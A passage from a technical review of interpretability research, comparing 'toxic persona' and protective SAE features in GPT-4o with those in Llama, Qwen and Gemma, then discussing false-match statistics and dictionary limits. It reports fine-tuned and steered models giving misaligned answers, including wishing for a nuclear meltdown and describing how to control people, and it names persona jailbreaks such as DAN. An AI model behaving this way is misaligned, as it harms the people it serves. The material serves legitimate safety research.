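They averaged this change over nine harmfully trained models and numbered the features by rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase out of 2.1 million. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and took the 40 that caused the most misbehaviour. For each, they found the highest steering strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten features they kept had ranks from 10 to 573, so the features that rose most were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour.

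Feature 10, the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character. Steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the models trained on harmful data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the suppression was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code, but not for the one trained on bad legal advice. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

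In web text, the feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German fighter pilot boasting about firing on a crowd in the Second World War. In chat logs, it activates most strongly on passages that users have flagged as offensive and on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules. The tokens with the highest activations often don't reveal what kind of character is speaking, so someone looking for this feature in an open dictionary should compare whole passages and give little weight to exactly which tokens activate most.

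Wang and colleagues also used 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions to measure how well the feature detects jailbreaks that tell the model to take on a new persona. The feature's peak activation was higher on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. Both collections are public, so outsiders can run them through an open dictionary and calculate the same percentages for a candidate feature. The 93% is the more useful figure to match, because a feature that responds to every kind of jailbreak would also do well in the comparison with ordinary instructions.

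#### Its role in harmful training

The feature's activation rose when as little as 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, but these models still scored 0% for misalignment. In these experiments, misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

Another test suggests why training activates the feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Activating the persona is therefore one way for the model to reduce its training loss on bad advice. The persona is also associated with many other kinds of bad behaviour, which would explain why such narrow training has broad effects.

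Most of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction. The strongest ones have directions that are more similar than those of random features, but not identical. They also cause different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. OpenAI therefore found several related features in GPT-4o, and an outsider's match for feature 10 could easily be a better match for one of the others.

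#### Features that harmful training weakens

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour studied the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Steering the models toward several of these features restored good behaviour. The most effective feature, whose activation had fallen furthest, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every harmfully trained model. The other successful features made the answers less coherent.

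Many of the weakened features caused little misalignment when Dupré la Tour steered the original model down with them, but steering with the persona features worked in both directions. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the weakened features as protective.

On web text, the most effective protective feature responds to explanatory writing, such as consumer advice. In chats, it fires most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Someone with only the web excerpts would probably search for a feature about consumer advice. Claude's assistant feature poses the same problem because it looks like a dialogue feature on web text.

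### The same experiment on Llama and Qwen

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Arditi and Chen did the work in May 2025, the month before OpenAI announced its results, and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's project. Their findings are therefore partly independent of OpenAI's, although they wrote them up afterwards with the comparison in mind.

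They trained dictionaries of 131,072 features for several layers of each model, then trained the models on bad medical advice. To rank the features, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply, averaged them over a set of medical questions, and subtracted the original model's average from the harmfully trained model's. They then compared the resulting vector **v** with each feature's decoder direction:

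$$s_i = \cos(\mathbf{v},\,\mathbf{d}_i), \qquad \mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{before}}$$

This ranking can differ from OpenAI's. If training moves the activations along a feature's direction, but not far enough for the feature to fire, the feature's average activation stays at zero. OpenAI's method would miss it, while $s_i$ could be high. The rankings can also differ because OpenAI's depends on the encoder and $s_i$ depends on the decoder. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

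Arditi and Chen examined the 200 features with the highest $s_i$ in each layer. They had Claude label each one and rate its relevance to misalignment. They also steered with each feature on 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet, and measured the change in the probability of the bad answer. The features with large effects were mostly in layers 7–11 of Llama's 32 and layers 11–15 of Qwen's 28. They chose ten features from each of two layers, Llama's layer 11 and Qwen's layer 15, to describe in detail.

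Several of these features resemble the ones OpenAI described. One Llama feature fires most strongly on "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to be evil. When the researchers steered the model toward this feature and offered it one wish, the model's answer was a nuclear meltdown. Another feature fires on emotional manipulation, and steering with it made the model describe how it would control people. Qwen has features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

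No single feature accounts for much of the change caused by training. The highest $s_i$ among the ten Llama features was 0.134, far above the cosine of about 0.016 that a random direction in Llama's activation space would typically have with **v**. But the share of the change along a direction is the square of the cosine, which here is less than 2%.

Arditi and Chen set all ten features to zero in each harmfully trained model and collected 64 answers to each of eight questions. The rate of misaligned answers fell substantially, and the answers stayed coherent. This is the strongest evidence that these features contribute to misalignment. Some misalignment remained, so other features or layers must also contribute.

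The ten features also became stronger, though by less, in models trained on *good* medical advice. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, with very low confidence, that the original chat models suppress such features and that any further training slightly weakens that suppression. Comparing a harmfully trained model only with the original, as they did, therefore mixes the effect of bad advice with the effect of further training in general.

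The ranking was fairly stable. In a follow-up with three training runs per model, 145 of Llama's top 200 features appeared in all three runs, including all ten chosen features. For Qwen, 158 of the top 200 appeared in all three, but only five of the ten chosen features did. These runs repeated the harmful training but kept the same SAE, so they don't show whether the same features would appear if the SAE were retrained.

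### Four open models in 2026

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues published a larger study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen, and Google DeepMind's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They also trained another copy on good answers about the same subject and subtracted its feature activations, which removes changes that any training on that subject would cause.

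After harmful training, models gave misaligned answers 16.67–35.00% of the time, depending on the model and subject. The rate never exceeded 0.42% for models trained on good answers.

The researchers sorted the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most by topic. Most had no obvious connection to misalignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens, but the same few relevant categories appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while features for refusals, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. The features that fell closely resemble the protective ones in GPT-4o.

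They then steered with 126 features picked by hand from the labels, and 25 caused misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. The table compares the best single feature in each model with the most harmful training run.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers, best feature | Misaligned answers, harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
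| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | About 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

To test whether strong steering with almost any feature might make a model misbehave, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features from each model's top 200. At the best strength for each feature, the random ones produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Choosing features by label clearly helped, although most of the hand-picked ones still failed. How much a feature had risen during training did not predict how well it steered, which fits the wide range of ranks among OpenAI's ten.

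Steering could also reduce misalignment. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, steering up with a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. Dupré la Tour's protective feature similarly reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4o.

Arditi and Chen had also singled out three of Llama's four successful features and one of Qwen's five. Both teams used the same dictionaries for these models, so the overlap shows that two ways of selecting features can lead to the same ones, but it can't show that features match across dictionaries.

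### Which open feature is the toxic persona?

Vetter and colleagues describe a Gemma 3 feature they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" as similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona. Llama has at least two plausible candidates for a similar feature. In the table, the study's percentages for steering up come from models without harmful training, while its percentages for steering down and the ranks of the open features come from models trained on bad medical advice.

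| | GPT-4o: toxic persona | Llama: evil persona | Llama: abusive control | Gemma 3: harmful jailbreak persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | Instructions to ignore safety rules and be evil | Abusive relationships and manipulation | Requests for an uncensored or evil assistant |
| Example texts | Quotations from immoral characters; persona jailbreaks | DAN jailbreaks | Gaslighting and coercion | Stories about villains; jailbreaks |
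| Steering up | Comically evil answers | Wish for destruction; 7% of answers misaligned | Wish to control people; 21% misaligned | Cruel plans from a "harmful assistant"; 62% misaligned |
| Steering down after harmful training | Suppresses misalignment, more fully in some models than others | From 23% to 10%, with more incoherence | From 23% to 7% | From 35% to 5% |
| Rank by increase during harmful training | 10th, averaged over nine models | 16th | 3rd | 120th |

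The best Llama match for OpenAI's toxic persona feature depends on which evidence is used. OpenAI's label includes dysfunctional relationships, which points to the abusive control feature. The chat examples point to the evil persona feature, which responds to persona jailbreaks as the toxic persona does. The Llama feature with the largest steering effect, at 25%, is neither of these, and it responds to propaganda and grandiose self-praise, which are not in OpenAI's description of the toxic persona.

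Gemma 3's feature matches GPT-4o's well in topic, examples and steering. Their vocabulary tokens also have similar themes, with "murderous" and "sadistic" on Gemma 3's list and "killing" and "executions" on GPT-4o's. But the ranks differ, and eight other Gemma 3 features also caused misalignment. Harmful training on a particular subject may draw on different features from the family in different models.

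These experiments found a similar family of features playing a similar role in GPT-4o and the open models. In both, narrow harmful training strengthens features for bad characters, jailbreaks and sarcasm, and some of these features can cause or suppress the resulting misbehaviour. None of the experiments ran the same texts through GPT-4o's dictionary and an open one to compare activations, so they don't match the toxic persona feature to a single feature in an open model.

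Matching by role suits closed models because it needs only a clear account of the experiment. An outsider repeats the training on an open model, ranks the features by how much they change, and tests the top ones by steering. A feature has to both change during training and affect the behaviour, so a match can't be just an accidental similarity between two labels. The weakness is that many features can pass both tests.

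Agreement in topic is weaker evidence than it looks. Vetter and colleagues prioritized labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier work had found such features, and anyone searching 200 labels for those subjects will probably find a few. The steering results are more convincing, because choosing features by their labels did not guarantee that they would change the model's answers.

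The studies also differ in ways that affect which features they could find:

| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the SAE | Pre-training text only | Web text, chats and a little harmful data | Existing public SAEs, including Arditi and Chen's |
| Model the SAE was trained on | Base model | Chat model | Varies |
| Harmful training data | Eight kinds of advice and insecure code | Medical advice | Medical, legal and security answers |
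| Comparison model | Original model | Original model | Copy trained on good answers |
| Ranking | Rise in activation over the whole prompt | Cosine with the change at the last token | Rise in activation over the whole prompt |
| Main test of behaviour | 44 open-ended prompts | 32 two-choice questions, then 8 open-ended ones | 8 open-ended questions, 30 answers each |

The SAE's training text may matter most. Arditi and Chen found far fewer relevant features with a Llama SAE trained on web text alone than with SAEs trained partly or wholly on chats. OpenAI found its persona features without any chat data, but it used a much larger dictionary and roughly 270 times as many training tokens. So a researcher who finds no persona feature in a small dictionary trained only on web text should try another dictionary before concluding that the model lacks one.

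The percentages aren't comparable across studies either. OpenAI graded answers using a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues did, and it replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Vetter and colleagues used the original Betley test and counted incoherent answers separately.

#### Human-written text

The closed and open experiments also gave similar results on what doesn't easily cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed text written by people, including wrong maths answers and insecure code. The toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive, and misaligned answers appeared only when many answers were also incoherent.

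Vetter and colleagues searched a million human-written web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features, then trained models on documents selected from the results. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on those produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent.

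The features therefore respond to villainous web text, but that text is not enough to produce the behaviour. Either the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text seems to matter, and the experiment doesn't show which. This is another reason, when matching features, to test what a feature does during training as well as what it fires on.

### From Dallas to Austin in Claude and Gemma

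Researchers have also traced a sequence of reasoning steps in both a closed and an open model, using *attribution graphs*, which map the features that drive a model's output on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers couldn't use an ordinary SAE because their graph had to show how Haiku computes later activations from earlier ones. They instead trained a *transcoder*, with 30 million features across all of Haiku's layers, and used these features in place of the neurons that process each token. This let them estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

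One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed two routes to the answer:

- In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for capitals, these activated features that make the model say "Austin".
- In the shortcut, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

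The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Haiku gave other state capitals. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This swap should not have worked if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

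Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later reported the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activated first, followed by features for saying "Austin", though Gemma's graph also contained shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. The two models differ greatly in ability, and the group calls Gemma relatively weak, so it could plausibly have relied on the shortcuts alone.

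This too is a match by role. The researchers grouped related features by hand, so "Texas" in each graph is a set of features, and they didn't have to match individual Gemma features to individual Claude features. The intermediate step is also easy to predict, because any model that works out the answer in two steps has to represent Texas somehow. The shared pattern is evidence that both models take that step on this kind of prompt. It is much weaker evidence that their Texas features would fire on the same texts elsewhere.

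The published Claude cases also come only from successes, and the Claude team found its graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. An outsider who tried to reproduce a randomly chosen Claude computation in Gemma would often have no clear graph to start from.

Both graphs also rely on transcoders, which could introduce similar patterns into different models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of numbers. Two models could therefore have similar graphs for a sum even if their underlying geometry differed. The California swap is good evidence that the Texas step in Haiku is more than a product of the transcoder, because it changed the real model's answer. Gemma's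 weights are public, so anyone can try the same swap in that model.

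## Error rates and what a match can establish

The persona and Dallas experiments matched whole families of features by their role. Matching one published feature to one open feature is harder, and nobody has measured how often such matches are wrong. Simple arithmetic can still show how strict a test has to be.

### The arithmetic of false matches

The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose a matcher tests one Claude feature against the 131,072 features of an open dictionary, and 1 unrelated feature in 10,000 passes the test. About 13 will pass by chance. Suppose also that a true counterpart exists for 30% of the Claude features searched and, when it exists, passes 95% of the time. The average search produces 0.285 correct passes and 13.1 wrong ones, so only about 2% of passes are correct.

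The share of passes that are right is called *precision*. If *N* is the number of open features, α the share of unrelated features that pass, π the chance that a counterpart exists and β the chance that it passes, then:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + N\alpha}$$

To reach 90% precision in this example, the test can let through only about 1 unrelated feature in 4 million. Larger dictionaries need stricter tests:

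| Unrelated features that pass | 16,384 open features | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 68% | 21% |
| 1 in 4 million | 99% | 90% | 52% |

Such a test is easy to build against features that rank texts at random, because one of them would rank all thirteen excerpts above thirteen controls only about once in 10 million tries. Related features, such as ones for San Francisco or for suspension bridges, are harder to rule out because the excerpts do involve those subjects. If the dictionary has 20 related features and each has a 30% chance of passing, they add six false matches on average, and precision stays below 5% however many excerpts the matcher uses. Better controls would therefore help more than extra excerpts. If they cut each related feature's chance of passing to 1%, precision would rise to about 59%.

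Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate also helps. But a counterpart exists in only 30% of cases here, so a matcher who always names a candidate can be right at most 30% of the time. "No match" therefore has to be an allowed answer.

The 30% figure may be too high. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries of 131,072 features for two text-embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. About 11,000 features (8%) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) had one of at least 0.5. With 8% in place of 30%, the test could accept at most 1 in 15 million unrelated features and still reach 90% precision.

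Dictionary size also limits how many features can have a match. Anthropic's 34M dictionary has about 12 million working features, so at most about 1% of them can have a one-to-one partner among 131,072 open features. For the 1M dictionary, the limit is about 13%. A published feature may be more likely than a random feature to have a partner, because many published features represent broad and common concepts.

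### Why matching evidence can't simply be multiplied

A candidate might have a similar label, fire on the published excerpts and pass a test based on the closed feature's explanation. If two of these tests each let through 1 unrelated feature in 10,000 and were independent, together they would let through 1 in 100 million. In the example above, a candidate that passed both would be a correct match more than 99% of the time.

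The tests aren't independent, because people and models usually write labels from the same examples. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write each explanation from 40 of the feature's activating examples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the same practice in a standard SAE benchmark. The benchmark scores each description on new texts, but the description still depends on the original examples.

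A closed feature might respond to any suspension bridge, but its strongest excerpts might all happen to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Its label will then probably name that bridge. A label search, an excerpt search and tests on texts written to fit the label will all wrongly favour an open feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, because all three depend on those excerpts.

To combine two pieces of evidence correctly, a matcher has to ask how much the later one adds once the earlier one is known. Write *T* for a true match, *F* for a false one, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two pieces of evidence:

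$$\frac{P(T \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(F \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid T)}{P(E_1\mid F)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid T,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid F,E_1)}$$

If a fifth of the false candidates that pass one test also pass the next, the 13.1 false matches fall only to 2.6. A candidate that passes both tests is then a true match about 9% of the time.

Steering results and maps of neighbouring features add more evidence for a match, because neither comes from the excerpts. Even steering results aren't fully independent, since Anthropic's researchers knew a feature's label when they chose the prompts.

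The choice of test texts can also make a match look better than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanations scored significantly lower on random text fragments than on sets that included the top-activating fragments.

### How publication affects the error rate

Companies publish features that are easy to understand or seem important for safety. Templeton and colleagues warn that the four features they used to measure specificity are "not intended to be a representative example" of their dictionaries. OpenAI found its ten persona features by searching 2.1 million features for strong effects.

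Matching results for published features therefore don't generalise to the whole dictionary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of a closed dictionary's features are striking, and that 60% of those have counterparts in the open model's dictionary, compared with 5% of the rest. If the company publishes only striking features, outsiders will find counterparts for up to 60% of the published features, although fewer than 6% of all the features in the dictionary have one.

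Selection also exaggerates effects. When researchers steer with 1,000 features and keep the strongest, some of those features will have had unusually large effects on the chosen prompts by chance. Their true counterparts in the open model will tend to show weaker effects, so a somewhat smaller effect is no reason to reject a candidate.

Outsiders can introduce the same bias. Someone who tries to match 40 Claude features and reports the three best pairs will have impressive examples even if most searches failed. A matching study should report how many features it tried and how many candidates it tested for each.

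### When a search finds no match

A failed search can mean that the open model doesn't represent the concept. More often, the cause may be the open dictionary.

#### Rare concepts and dead features

A dictionary can lack features for many concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in Anthropic's 34M dictionary. For each borough, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it, took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet explain them. A person then judged whether any of the five explanations singled out the borough. If none did, the borough counted as missing.

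Frequency explained much of which concepts had features. The team checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories. This threshold implies that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the team couldn't tell whether frequency matters because of what Claude learned or because of what the SAE was trained on.

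Dead features make a dictionary smaller than it appears. If 35% of the features in a dictionary of 131,072 were dead, as in Anthropic's 4M dictionary, about 85,000 would be left to match. Anyone estimating whether a concept is common enough to have its own feature should count only the working features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with widely varying frequencies and about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a dictionary of the same size. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a dictionary is nearly complete.

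#### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has some features that are new and others that repeat or divide those of a smaller one. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M and classed about 35% of the larger dictionary's features as new. One GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure". The most similar feature in a 768-feature dictionary was for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35.

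Bussmann and Leask then checked whether the smaller dictionary stored the same information differently. When the "make sure" feature was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.293 in the larger dictionary and by 0.589 in the smaller one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing something that GPT-2 represents. A matcher can adapt this check by comparing an open dictionary's reconstruction error on the published excerpts with its error on the controls. A much larger error on the excerpts suggests that the dictionary, rather than the model, lacks the concept.

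*Absorption* is harder to notice. A broad feature stops firing on some cases it should cover because a narrower feature fires on them instead. In an example that Paulo and Belrose mention, a feature for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. An open feature for bridges might likewise not fire on the Golden Gate Bridge if a narrower feature covers it. A matcher testing the bridges feature as a counterpart to Claude's transit infrastructure feature could then reject it for missing an obvious bridge.

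Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries solve this problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes absorption as a consequence of the sparsity objective that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't resolve. The atomic theory, published in October 2026, is more optimistic. It assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and that an SAE which activates a suitable number of features at once learns the most common atoms first. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, a dictionary with *m* features is guaranteed to recover that atom when:

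$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the *m*-th most common one, and *C* is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the condition covers rarer atoms.

In the theory, splitting and absorption occur at intermediate dictionary sizes. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one feature, an SAE learns a blend that fires on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn all the atoms, so one feature again fires on every pet.

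The researchers found this pattern in a group of features for text beginning with the letter "a". The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter prefix that activated the broadest feature in the group:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, narrower features had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries activate more features at once, so a tight limit on active features may be the main cause.

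About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had counterparts in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features, and more common features were more likely to persist. The experiments used embedding models, and the researchers suggest testing the residual stream of language models next. The theory also predicts that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong. If so, some of the published Claude features are blends. The neighbouring features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, for example, may share a "San Francisco" atom.

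Korznikov and colleagues' result looks less favourable, because their SAEs recovered few true features even with a dictionary of the right size. Their artificial space was very crowded, with 32 features for every dimension, so it may not meet the theory's assumption that small sets of features remain easy to tell apart. Nobody yet knows which situation is closer to Claude's.

A search for a match should cover several dictionaries of different sizes for the same open model, because a broad Claude feature could have a counterpart in a small dictionary and a very large one but not in the ones in between.

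#### What a failed search shows

Failing to find a matching feature in one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an open model represents a concept, and that a search finds the matching feature 40% of the time when it does. After a failed search, the chance that the model represents the concept falls only to about 84%. A more direct test is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations without using the SAE. If probes trained on good examples at several layers also fail, the case for a real difference between the models is much stronger. Even then, the model might represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

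### Does a match concern the models or the method?

Two dictionaries could also match because their SAEs were trained on similar text or with the same method. Such a match would be weak evidence of what either language model had learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. The copies couldn't predict text, but their SAE features often received explanation scores similar to those of the trained models. The gap narrowed as model size increased. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to roughly chance.

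The interpretable features in the random-network control may come from the text itself. A random network still turns the same word into related activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. Language also has many words and topics that each appear rarely, and an SAE is designed to pick out this kind of pattern. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this structure or even amplify it, but they leave the mechanism open.

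The features did differ in how abstract they were. To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $q_i(v)$ is the share of feature *i*'s total activation that falls on token *v* in its top examples, the spread is:

$$H_i = -\sum_v q_i(v)\log q_i(v)$$

A feature that fires on only one token has a spread of zero. In the trained models, the average spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't increase with depth. A match between two single-word features is therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same thing, because the word alone could produce both features.

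Abstract features are much harder to explain this way. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although Anthropic trained the SAE only on text. A random network cannot learn that a photograph and a Japanese sentence refer to the same bridge. A matcher could run pictures of the bridge through an open model that accepts images, such as Gemma 3, and check whether the candidate feature fires on them too.

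For other features, the matcher can train an SAE on a randomised copy of the open model and repeat the search there. If the best candidate from the random copy scores as well as the one from the real model, the match doesn't depend on anything the open model learned. This requires extra training, but Heap and colleagues used only 100 million tokens per SAE in their main experiments.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature. A third version let the decoder directions move, but only to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones:

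| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good explanation score and a successful steering test therefore don't show that an SAE found the model's own units. However, a cosine limit of 0.8 still lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is enough to move it well towards a meaningful direction. An SAE trained under that limit is better described as lightly trained than as random.

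Evidence also suggests that SAE features reflect more than their training text. In the atomic-features study, researchers trained SAEs for the same embedding model on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the directions recurred. For principal component analysis, a standard method which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Similar data alone doesn't explain that difference. But these SAEs shared a model, so the result can't show how much agreement to expect between models.

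### The case for neurons

A more basic objection is that SAE features may be the wrong thing to match. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on *neurons*, the individual units inside a model's layers. Many had concluded that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and SAEs were meant to separate them. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its "poles" and estimates, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job.

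The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A judge given a written description of a neuron could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts 95% of the time. Random texts are easy to reject, so this result may be better evidence that the descriptions capture a neuron's general topic than that they capture exactly which texts activate it.

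Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, also support the use of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron fires didn't mention "John". Labels based on activating texts can therefore miss what a neuron does, as they can for SAE features.

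The replies mostly concern how far these results generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a complete account of one token still involves many neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because similar tokens had been sorted into the same group. Grouping tokens with a standard clustering method had almost the same effect. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

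testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over. That uncertainty applies to Claude and GPT-4o.

The two approaches may each suit a different part of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on the residual stream, where, on this view, SAEs would still be useful. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features just copied neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the features they tested in the 1M dictionary, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

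If neurons turn out to be the natural units, published SAE features will still indicate which concepts Claude represents. A match between one of these features and another model's feature would show that both models carry similar information in a form an SAE can extract, but not that either model uses the feature as a single unit in its computations. Switching to neurons wouldn't make matching easier for outsiders, because it would still require activations from both models.

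### A hidden-dictionary test

The error rate of matching is measurable. Researchers can treat an open dictionary as closed, match its features from partial evidence, then reveal the dictionary and count the mistakes. No published study appears to have done this, so the following is a proposal:

1. Choose two open models from different developers. The hidden dictionary should be much larger than the searchable one, as Claude's is.
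2. Run both models on the same large body of text, align their tokens and calculate activation correlations. Before any matching starts, decide what counts as a true counterpart, such as a correlation of at least 0.7, and record which hidden features have one, several or none.
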